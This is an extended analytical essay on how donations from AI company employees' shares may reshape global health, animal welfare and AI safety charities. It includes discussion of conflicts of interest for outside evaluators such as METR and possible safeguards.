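The newspaper test is less reliable. It might have discouraged some lavish spending in 2022, but accepting FTX's money would easily have passed the test because newspapers were still praising Bankman-Fried. Ordinary checks on donors would probably have missed the fraud too, since professional investors with far more access had missed it. Charities could have limited the damage by keeping reserves and not treating promised grants as income. Both precautions would work equally well against a fall in Anthropic's shares.

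Anschell's call for new organisations also warrants some caution, because the Future Fund asked for ambitious, fast-growing projects and found fewer than it hoped, even with plenty of money to offer. A donor who wants to avoid both weak projects and résumé padders could make a small first grant and give more as the group proves itself. Paying in stages exposes the charity to changes in the share price between payments, but the donor can remove most of that risk by having her donor-advised fund sell enough shares at the start to cover every instalment.

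## Global health and animal charities preparing for rapid growth

Several charities that have nothing to do with AI are already expanding, although most employees of AI companies can't yet donate their shares. GiveWell has doubled its research staff, GiveDirectly is building a supply chain for mobile phones, and a fund for animal charities has asked them for growth plans. If the donations come late or go elsewhere, some of this preparation will be wasted.

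### Coefficient's billion dollars for GiveWell

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell-recommended health and anti-poverty programmes from $175 million to $1 billion, almost as much as it had committed over the previous decade.

Coefficient's main reason was much like Kaufman's for giving early. It expects Good Ventures and other donors to give far more later, and hopes that money now will help charities prepare. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says that much of the expected funding depends on "extremely volatile assets", which are almost certainly AI shares.

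A secondary reason was that if AI makes the whole world much richer, poor countries will need less charity later, which favours spending a fixed budget sooner.

Coefficient calls the increase a "one-off surge", so GiveWell can't count on it in 2027. If Coefficient went back to $175 million and nobody replaced the other $825 million, GiveWell would have a larger staff but far less money to grant.

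GiveWell's research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in 2025, expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, and is preparing for several times that. Some of the growth comes from larger grants. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which Coefficient described as its largest grant ever.

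Coefficient also wants other organisations to be able to spend large sums. In September it offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million to people starting or expanding funds for neglected problems in global health and wellbeing. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), the organisation will favour funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors over several years.

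The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that people who give millions should now pay for this kind of new capacity instead of adding to GiveWell's budget. Its author runs a smaller global health fund and discloses the conflict of interest. The post also warns, fairly, that Coefficient and GiveWell now both depend on the same volatile wealth that the plan is meant to prepare for.

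### How a larger budget lowers the threshold

Absorptive capacity is how much more money an organisation or field can spend before each extra dollar does much less good. GiveWell's method makes this unusually easy to see because its researchers estimate how much good each programme does per dollar and compare this with a benchmark, the value of giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices adjusted for local purchasing power.

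Doubling that person's consumption for a year counts as one unit of value. At the benchmark, a dollar produces about 0.003 units, according to GiveWell (2026), so each unit costs about $333. A programme rated at six times the benchmark, or 6x, produces a unit for about $56.

GiveWell sets its threshold so that it expects to be able to fund every programme above it. When it expects more money, it lowers the threshold and funds programmes it would otherwise have rejected. Early in 2026 it moved from 8x to 6x, which it thinks may add about $90 million in grants this year.

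The table applies these figures to a $1 billion budget. The average ratings are assumptions, though GiveWell says that most of its grants rate well above the threshold.

| Grants | Amount | Assumed average rating | Units of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8x | $910 million | 10x | 27.3 million |
| Between 6x and 8x | $90 million | 7x | 1.9 million |
| Total | $1 billion | 9.7x | 29.2 million |

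The least effective grant that GiveWell will now make does 25% less good per dollar than before, but the average falls by only about 3%. The funding threshold matters more than the average to a donor deciding whether to add money, because the programmes rated 10x would get funding without her.

GiveWell's budget is growing about 2.3-fold between 2025 and 2026. Under the logarithmic rule that Kaufman used for early giving, its threshold should have fallen from 8x to about 3.4x. It fell only to 6x, which suggests that global health can absorb extra money better than his rule implies. But GiveWell also had many more researchers looking for programmes, and cuts in foreign aid had left some good ones without funding. GiveWell chose 6x before Coefficient announced the $1 billion, and may lower the threshold again.

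Coefficient halved its own threshold for global health and wellbeing, to what it thinks is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's weakest grants, at 6x, should therefore do more good than Coefficient's weakest, which is one reason Coefficient sent so much of its extra money there. The comparison is uncertain because GiveWell calls its estimates "extremely rough" and Coefficient had to convert between two scales.

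### Why cash transfers set a floor

GiveDirectly sends money to very poor households and lets them spend it as they like. GiveWell now estimates that GiveDirectly's main programme does three to four times as much good as the benchmark, which is below the 6x threshold. According to GiveDirectly, GiveWell directed no money to it between 2015 and 2024. GiveWell has since paid for pilots of new versions of the programme, which it rates at 4x to 6x in *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026).

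Cash transfers become important when better programmes run out. A donor who can always fund cash transfers at 3x or 4x has no reason to fund a health programme at 2x, so extra money for global health should never do much less good than cash transfers. If GiveWell's threshold kept falling at the rate of the past year, it would reach 4x at a budget of about $3.3 billion a year and 3x at nearly $8 billion. This is a crude projection from two data points, but AI donors could plausibly give that much.

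The floor holds only if cash transfers can absorb very large sums without becoming less effective. Bed nets become less effective as spending grows, because a malaria charity first covers the places where nets save the most lives and then has to move to places where they save fewer. Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, writes in *The Absorption Problem* that the Against Malaria Foundation spends roughly $100 million to $150 million a year and that the worldwide funding gap for nets is in the hundreds of millions, not billions.

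By contrast, the millionth poor household probably benefits about as much from $1,000 as the first. Roughly 800 million people live in extreme poverty. If donors gave $10 billion a year, and each $1,000 reached a household of five, reaching everyone once would take 16 years.

Donors can also fund cash transfers instead of holding money while they look for something better. Rob Reich, the political theorist, told Asterisk's audience that anyone unsure what to fund should give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, or to a charity GiveWell recommends, instead of leaving it in a donor-advised fund. A short wait can still be worthwhile, because a 6x programme does about 70% more good than cash transfers at 3.5x. A wait of several years for programmes nobody has found yet is harder to defend.

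### Phones, permits and the strain of growing fast

GiveDirectly could not immediately hand out billions of dollars. It says it planned $90 million of lump-sum transfers in 2025, about 70% of its work. Recipients need a mobile phone to receive the money, and GiveDirectly offers one for about $15, usually subtracted from the first payment. KSL reported that GiveDirectly spent months identifying what would hold back faster growth and secured investments in 2026 to supply many more phones. At that price, a million phones would cost only $15 million, so delivering them to the right villages is probably harder than paying for them.

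Getting permission to operate takes GiveDirectly longer than buying phones. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Scoping Grant for New Program Variations (March 2025)* argues that the charity can reach new populations rapidly, but Allardice says starting work in a new country takes one to two years and often requires approval from a minister or president. GiveDirectly once neglected its relations with officials in Uganda, and when rumours spread that it was buying votes, nobody in government would vouch for it. GiveDirectly took two years to recover from the shutdown that followed.

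In 2020, GiveDirectly went from delivering $40 million a year to about $250 million because of the pandemic. The money reached hundreds of thousands of families, but Allardice writes that many staff burned out, that the charity took operational risks he would not take again, and that in several places it avoided catastrophe only by luck.

Programmes can also lose their effect as they grow. In a Kenyan experiment that Allardice cites, hiring teachers on contract raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations when a nonprofit ran the scheme, but had no detectable effect when the government ran it. This is part of the reason large sums are hard to spend, as Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy warned. Allardice argues that giving cash involves fewer things that can go wrong, though he admits that he has an interest in making that case.

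Some prospective donors already want charities to prepare. Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, told a podcast from the health-software company Dimagi about a dinner with half a dozen people whose giving accounts held AI shares. He asked how they would divide $100 between improving GiveDirectly's work, raising more money and preparing to handle more money. Each put $80 into preparation. The sample is tiny, and people who dine with him probably like cash transfers more than most of their colleagues do.

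Charities can also make it easier for donors to give. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) note in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that sponsors of donor-advised funds usually charge fees on the assets they hold, so they earn less when donors make grants. They want independent evaluators to identify good projects, and they want charities to help donors complete grants quickly. Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and both men's organisations would benefit from these changes. Still, busy engineers do need specific projects to fund.

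### Animal groups without a floor

Animal charities are much smaller, so a few donors could change the field quickly. In February 2026, Animal Charity Evaluators paid its recommended charities $1.9 million, the second-largest payment in its fund's history (*Recommended Charity Fund*, 2026). It had paid $0.8 million the previous August. One Anthropic employee with $20 million could fund both payments every year for seven years.

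Funding has already risen. In *The animal welfare movement could scale fast*, the EA Animal Welfare Fund asks advocates to set aside time now to write ambitious, concrete plans, and offers to help. The fund says it isn't lowering its standards to spend more money. Maintaining those standards will be difficult if donations grow faster than good plans, because animal welfare has no equivalent of cash transfers to absorb the surplus.

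Campaigns also become harder to expand once opponents notice them. Allardice, who formerly ran the petition site Change.org, has repeatedly seen large spending provoke organised opposition. If a campaign against caging hens had ten times the budget, it could face much better-funded opposition from the poultry industry and achieve much less than ten times as much.

In *The AI windfall*, a longtime funder of animal groups welcomes better pay for advocates. When the funder began making grants in 2016, many of the movement's leaders slept on other people's couches to save money. The funder worries less about corruption than about a rush of newcomers and the effects of some groups receiving far more money than others.

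Cameron Meyer Shorb, the director of Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that his group has tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful" in approaching donors, because anyone who can get a newly rich employee's phone number will be "knocking down their door". He expects midsize donors and philanthropic advisers to matter a great deal. Working through advisers makes sense for a small charity with an unusual cause, since one adviser who understands research on wild animals could mention it to dozens of clients.

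### What happened to MacKenzie Scott's recipients

The best evidence on sudden large gifts comes from a three-year study of charities funded by MacKenzie Scott. She usually gave without warning and set no conditions on how or when to spend the money. Beasley (2023), in *Some funders skeptical of MacKenzie Scott's philanthropic giving style*, reports that other funders feared recipients, especially grassroots groups, could not handle so much money or would face a "financial cliff" when it ran out.

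The final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on a mid-2024 survey answered by 813 of the more than 1,900 recipients invited. It also compares the tax filings of about 1,000 recipients with those of some 1,600 nonprofits of similar size, field and sources of income. The researchers' employer, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, had received $10 million from Scott but used other donors' money for the study.

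The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget the year before. Two years later, the median recipient had grown faster than similar nonprofits and was financially stronger.

| Two years after the gift | Scott's recipients | Similar nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending | Nearly 50% | About 25% |
| Growth in fundraising costs | 40% | Little change |
| Cash reserves, in months of spending | Twice as many | |
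| Investments relative to spending | Rose | Little change |

Reserves would be expected to grow after a gift that size, so the pace of spending is more informative. Recipients that received money in 2020 had spent a median of 60% by 2024, and only 15% of all recipients had spent everything. Half of the leaders said that fundraising had become easier, while 13% said it had become harder. Only 7% had heard from a funder that it was leaving because of Scott's gift.

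The feared collapse had not happened by 2024, but most recipients had not yet reached the point where it could. About 28% expected at least some difficulty paying for work the gift had started, including 7% who expected a lot. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers thought the full effects could take decades to understand.

The evidence that the gifts improved programmes is weaker. More than half of the leaders who had started or expanded programmes called them very successful. But they were judging their own work, and the information they most commonly collected was the number of people served. Charities that had struggled may also have been less willing to answer the survey, and the researchers could not check whether this happened.

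Charities with budgets below $2.8 million were no more likely than larger ones to report problems or fear a funding cliff, which is evidence against the worry about grassroots groups. But Scott's advisers looked for stable finances, experienced leaders and several years of results, so the study provides little evidence about tiny, newly founded groups.

AI donors may also want charities to grow much faster than Scott's recipients, which increased their spending by about half over two years. Many would like to support projects that can absorb two or three times as much money the next year, according to *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a guide for charities. GiveDirectly's experience in 2020 is a closer precedent for a charity that triples in a year, although GiveDirectly was already an established organisation.

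A young charity could come closer to the position of Scott's recipients by asking for money with no spending deadline. A charity with a $1 million budget that receives $5 million could raise its spending by 25% a year and still have more than $3 million of the gift after two years, even if its other income never grew. A donor who expects AI to transform the world by 2030 might reject that plan, but it would give the charity time to find out whether its larger programme worked.

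### What the donors seem to want

Nobody appears to have published a survey of which causes Anthropic's employees prefer, and grant records rarely identify the employees. The public evidence consists mostly of pledges, conference registrations and political donations. According to Transformer, by March 2026 Anthropic's staff had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including prominent advocates of AI safety laws. These donations confirm that some employees care about AI policy, but they are a poor guide to charitable giving because American law caps gifts to candidates and doesn't make them tax-deductible.

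Charities' accounts of their conversations with donors over-represent people who are already interested in their work. An employee who plans to give everything to her old school, for example, has no reason to meet Shorb or Allardice. Donors may also choose causes that few effective altruists would have predicted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that at least one Anthropic co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children.

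Alexander Berger of Coefficient expects donors to defer to organisations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls about half of the expected money. Many Anthropic employees who use the match may give to universities, hospitals, churches and local charities, as other well-paid Americans do. But support for effective altruism is probably strongest among the early employees with the most shares, so mainstream causes could attract most donors but receive less than half the money.

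Reich thinks new donors should consider universities, which could take $100 million or even $1 billion fairly quickly, and journalism, which has lost much of its income to the internet. Clara Collier, Asterisk's editor, replied that student numbers are falling and that small experimental colleges already struggle. Allardice is more sceptical of institutions that can take any sum, such as museums with endowments, because being able to spend money easily does not show how much good the money does. Mainstream charities with a specific plan and some evidence of results should therefore have a better chance with these donors than charities that are only well known.

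Bay Area nonprofits can be more confident about company money than about employees' gifts. Anthropic has promised them $50 million, and the OpenAI Foundation already makes grants to community groups. In the earlier model's middle case, 1% of the yearly grants from employees' shares and the match would be $59 million, more than Anthropic's entire local promise. There is no evidence yet on whether local groups will get that 1%. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people absorbed in technology jobs have often had little time to understand their communities' problems. A food bank or shelter could start by inviting employees to visit and asking the community foundations that manage local donors' accounts to recommend it.

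## AI safety groups funded by people at AI companies

Some of the nonprofits that Anthropic's employees are most likely to support also check the company's claims about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) when explaining why the company had committed to outside review of its risk reports only once its models became extremely capable. He wanted reviewers with no connections that could create or suggest a conflict of interest. He wrote that this could be difficult because many employees move in AI safety circles and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the reports.

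### What Anthropic asks of its reviewers

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) prohibits organisations that review the company's risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest either, or be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. These rules do not mention donations from Anthropic staff.

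A charity that owned Anthropic shares would clearly break this rule, but one that had received $5 million in cash from Anthropic engineers probably wouldn't, because it would hold no asset whose value depends on the company. It might still hope for another $5 million next year, and that gift would depend on the engineers' goodwill and the price of their shares.

The policy also rules out any team that relies "entirely" on work for Anthropic and its competitors for its income and standing. Read literally, this rule would allow a group that got 90% of its income from Anthropic's staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve every reviewer, so it could still reject such a group. A clearer rule would treat regular donations from employees as a financial interest and set a limit on them.

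### Why reviewers matter more in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month President Trump presented a voluntary accord encouraging AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Some American states are also legislating for audits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", because nobody has settled who should pay evaluators.

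By mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit where Jeff Kaufman works, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic wants such evaluators to own no Anthropic shares and not to depend on the company for money, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

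Outsiders can repeat a test of a public model but not an assessment based on a company's internal records, so they have to trust whoever wrote the assessment. Reuters also reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that takes no money from the industry might still worry that a company would not invite it back.

### What evaluators will accept

METR appears to have the strictest published funding rule among the well-known evaluators. It takes no payment from AI companies, although it uses a lot of free access to their models. It also refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, the handful that build the most advanced models.

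METR's rule on donations from AI company staff used to be less strict. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post (*ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*) that METR was open to gifts from company staff as long as they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies' executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. The full ban leaves less room for argument about who counts as senior.

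METR is well funded despite the ban. It said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*. That is about an eighth of what the funders on Manifund's list gave to the whole field in 2025. Some industry wealth may still reach METR indirectly. Its supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and Anthropic's staff could give to a pool whose managers then choose METR without any employee directing the gift. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

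Epoch AI's *Support us* says that Epoch, which measures AI progress, gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with companies such as Google. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a model that had done well on the test. Epoch's contract had barred it from telling even the mathematicians who wrote the problems, and it later said that it should have negotiated harder for permission.

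FAR.AI, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, does paid consulting for developers. Its *We are committed to transparency* says that it will disclose what share of its revenue comes from this work, and that it has turned down contracts that would restrict its right to publish. Those rules cover companies, but according to Transformer, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policies on donations from AI companies' employees in March 2026.

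The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, takes nearly the opposite view from METR. When it launched in January 2026, its founder, Miles Brundage, said its donors included current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. He argued that these people knew about the companies' problems and wanted more accountability.

### Which groups the donors choose

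Donors can change a field by supporting work they like. A 2026 forum essay, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, gives the fullest version of this worry. Its title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about systems that produce results nobody in them wants. The forum essay predicts that Anthropic's staff, even without coordinating, will favour groups whose evaluations and research fit the company's plans, and give little to groups that would stop it or put it under outside authority. It describes a field as captured when funding weakens the field's ability to reach conclusions that threaten the funders, even if the funders are behaving well at the time.

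A commenter added that the selection starts at hiring. People who think building frontier AI is indefensible will rarely apply to Anthropic, so they won't have shares to give to PauseAI. This would skew donations away from PauseAI even if owning stock had never changed any employee's views.

The essay predicts that, if the worry is right, over the next five years money from Anthropic shares will exceed 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the field. The first prediction is plausible. In the earlier model's middle case, employees' shares and the match would provide $1.5 billion a year for AI safety. Adding the $1.85 billion that funders expected to give in 2026 would bring the total to $3.35 billion, about 45% of which would come from the shares and the match.

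The author also predicted that METR would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found substantial funding from government or other sources outside the industry. The $71 million METR raised shows how important that exception is, though few other evaluators are famous enough to raise as much.

Slower growth alone would not prove bias, since donors may have good reasons to doubt a group. A better test would be to show Anthropic employees pairs of proposals that independent judges had rated equally good, with one proposal in each pair constraining the company. If employees consistently preferred the proposal that didn't constrain Anthropic, and similar donors without Anthropic stock did not, the employees' stock or jobs would be the likely reason.

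Groups that want a halt could receive more money and still lose influence. Suppose they have $30 million in a field with $500 million in total funding, or 6%. If Anthropic's donors give them another $15 million while the field grows to $2 billion, their share falls to just over 2%.

### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, believes that Open Philanthropy, a major funder now called Coefficient Giving, has already rejected a group to protect Anthropic. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that in 2023 it gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause in AI development. She says she now knows it did this "because they serve Anthropic's interests", and accuses it of lying to her. Coefficient does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly.

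Elmore has some grounds for suspicion. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy had also funded animal groups that run pressure campaigns against companies selling eggs from caged hens, so it had no general objection to confronting businesses.

But these facts don't show why it turned her down. Its staff may have thought that a pause was unachievable or that protests would make AI safety look extreme. Moskovitz also disliked being held responsible for controversial grantees. Elmore's charge would be stronger if internal notes from 2023 discussed Anthropic's interests, and weaker if they recorded the same reasons she was given.

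Open Philanthropy's conflict-of-interest policy required staff who investigated grants to list relatives, partners, close friends and financial interests that might affect their judgement, and to update the list at least once a year. A manager can use such a list to reassign a grant, but the policy helps much less when the conflict involves a founder or the couple who provide the money.

Tallinn's giving is evidence that AI investors will sometimes fund their own opponents. PauseAI US lists SFF as a funder, and most of SFF's money has come from him. Employees might be less willing because, unlike investors, they would have to face colleagues at work after funding a protest against their company.

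Nobody seems to have published a full count of the money going to groups that want AI development halted. The known figures vary enormously:

- PauseAI US withdrew $100,000 that it had raised for early 2025 on the grant platform Manifund, where PauseAI US lists one donation of $90,000.
- MIRI, which wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025. SFF agreed to match the first $1.6 million.
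- The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

Street campaigns therefore seem to have much less money than research and policy groups with similar aims. Part of the reason may be legal. Elmore, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, noted that many charitable funders exclude political organisations. PauseAI, a separate group with its own leaders, argues that funders badly neglect building a public movement.

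### Self-censorship

A group that hopes for a grant may soften a criticism without anyone asking it to. Moskovitz admitted in 2024 that his decisions had a chilling effect, and several hundred donors from one company could have a similar effect. It would be hard to detect, because readers can't see what a group chose not to write.

METR has criticised Anthropic despite its close ties to the company. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked ways AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage.

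But METR's frankness isn't evidence of how a group behaves when it depends on Anthropic's staff for money. Researchers could look for an effect by having readers rate how critical several evaluators' reports are, without knowing who wrote them. They could compare reports from before and after the lock-up ends in 2027. If groups that accept staff donations became gentler towards Anthropic but not towards Google, self-censorship would be a likely explanation. Researchers could also survey evaluators' staff anonymously about whether they had dropped a finding or avoided a topic because they feared losing money.

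### Charities that still hold the stock

A charity that keeps donated Anthropic shares benefits when the company prospers. If an evaluator holds $8 million of the stock and publishes a finding that lowers the price by 5%, it loses $400,000, which could have paid for a researcher. It would have avoided that loss by selling the shares when they arrived.

A donor-advised fund (DAF) can create a weaker version of the same conflict. The evaluator owns no stock, but the account that supports it might, and a fall in the share price would leave less money for future grants. Few reports could move the share price of a company worth over $1 trillion, so this is a minor concern for most technical research. It matters more for a group campaigning for a law that could halve the company's value.

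Holdings are easier to document than motives. Charities could publish when they received and sold shares, and sponsors of donor-advised funds could report how much stock they still held in each AI company. It would be suspicious if a charity published its harshest findings about a company only after selling its shares in that company. The OpenAI Foundation has by far the largest known holding of this kind.

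Some people have sold their shares to remove the conflict. Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, sold all her OpenAI equity to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work.

### Friends and former colleagues

A safety group that refuses donations can still have personal ties to AI companies. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, in which a company sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. METR now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under a policy Karnofsky helped to rewrite. According to El Destape, METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's ties to people connected with Anthropic.

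Karnofsky is an extreme example. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), but 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes that his wife's stake would have kept people from seeing him as independent wherever he worked.

Anthropic's rule covers relatives, partners and housemates, but not close friends or former colleagues. Grantmakers have considered wider rules. Open Philanthropy asked about close friends and mentors, and a draft *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy* for the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grantmaker, covered more than direct financial and professional ties. Anthropic could require reviewers to disclose such relationships without banning them, because a ban would exclude many of the people who know enough to review a frontier model.

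Personal trust can also help evaluators find problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account.

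A company could test the effect of social ties by giving the same confidential evidence to two equally skilled teams, one with friends at the company and one without. If the teams with friends repeatedly judged the risks to be lower, the ties would probably be affecting their judgement. Anthropic could try this with its risk reports, since its policy already allows several reviewers.

### What sponsorship does elsewhere

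The strongest evidence that research tends to favour whoever pays for it, known as the funding effect, comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
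|---|---|---|
| Results favour the sponsor's product | 27% more often | 19% to 37% more |
| Conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 34% more often | 19% to 51% more |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 17% less often | 2% to 30% less |

If half of the independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). The difference in results may come from choices those measures don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. Companies may also avoid paying for trials they expect to fail.

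Research on technology companies is thinner. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the public records of computer science professors at four leading North American universities, including people who worked on AI ethics. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. The study did not measure whether funded professors reached conclusions more favorable to those companies.

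*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of the studies it examined in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry, and that most of those ties went undisclosed. Studies with ties tended to pay less attention to the effects of the platforms' own large-scale features. This doesn't show that the money caused the difference, because companies may prefer researchers who already study other topics. The same pattern in research funded by Anthropic's donors would be a concern whatever its cause, because it would leave some questions with little funding.

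The medical figures can't be applied directly to AI safety charities. A drug company often designs the trial, owns the data and can delay publication. An Anthropic engineer who gives to an evaluator does none of this, and her colleagues may support rival evaluators. She is also giving away her own wealth, while the drug company is trying to sell a product.

However, the match makes the distinction between employees and their company less clear. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic provides 550 million of the 792 million shares in the employee programme, or 69%. For an early employee with a three-for-one match, it provides three-quarters of the gift. A charity that accepts donations from staff but not from the company would have to decide how to classify a matched donation, and it may not be able to tell the two sets of shares apart once they are in a DAF.

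### The case for taking the money

AI company employees may be unusually good at choosing safety projects. They see new models before the public does and know which tests the companies find easy to pass. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees used their money to improve their own industry, because they know it best. He also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and said he wanted accountability for the whole industry.

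Many of the likely donors also cared about AI safety before they were wealthy. If a researcher gave a tenth of her student income to safety work in 2018 and then joined Anthropic, her stock can't be the reason she supports the same work in 2027. Her earlier beliefs explain both the job and the donations. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic has bought her opinions, but people who refused to work there are still missing from this group of donors.

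Donors at the same company can disagree strongly. The forum essay acknowledges that some Anthropic employees may be critical of the company's safety policy and might fund groups close to PauseAI. Donations from one employee in a hundred could make a large difference to a group as small as PauseAI US. If a single employee with $20 million gave it 5% of that, the group would receive $1 million, ten times what it withdrew from Manifund.

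Refusing the money could also leave the companies' critics too weak to check them. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build tests fast enough and to answer all of AI developers' safety claims. Barnes explained that METR has to compete for staff with the companies it examines, which pay far more. An evaluator that can't afford good researchers may miss a dangerous flaw, even if it takes no money linked to those companies.

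The case for accepting donations from staff is much stronger for some groups than for others. A team that develops safer training methods can publish its work for anyone to test, so a donor's conflict of interest does limited harm. Evaluators tell the public whether to trust a company, so they are of little use if the public distrusts them. One forum commenter quoted by Transformer warned that opponents could portray such groups as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". METR could raise enough elsewhere to avoid that risk, but a new evaluator with three staff might have to accept some industry money or close.

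### Safeguards

**Caps on income from one company's staff.** METR's old limit of just under half its income was too high to offer much protection, because losing that money would have nearly halved its budget. A limit of 10% would let an evaluator survive the loss. A group that had raised $71 million elsewhere could then accept about $7.9 million from Anthropic's staff. The cap should include donations from former employees who still hold stock, and any matching shares. Donors would need to cooperate, because a grant from a donor-advised fund can arrive without the donor's name.

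Selling donated shares as soon as they arrive already makes sense as protection against a crash, and it also nearly eliminates the charity's own financial interest in the share price. Donors can ask the sponsors of their donor-advised funds to do the same. A quick sale doesn't affect the donor's remaining shares or her feelings about her employer, but it has so little downside that it should be a minimum requirement.

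**Pooled funds with independent grantmakers.** If many employees pay into one fund and outsiders choose the grants, a charity has less reason to please any particular donor. The best evidence for separating payment from choice is an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

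The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the central pool. AI companies could copy it fully only if they stopped choosing their own evaluators. An employee-funded pool could adopt the easier part by collecting several years' money at once and letting managers who own no Anthropic stock decide where it goes. Managers who had to ask the same donors for money every December would still face some of the pressure the pool is meant to remove.

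**Disclosure.** People can't judge a conflict of interest they don't know about, as the FrontierMath contributors found. PauseAI has proposed asking donors who give more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI, without automatically refusing their money. Political groups may reveal much less. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises people who want AI companies to be more open for using a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

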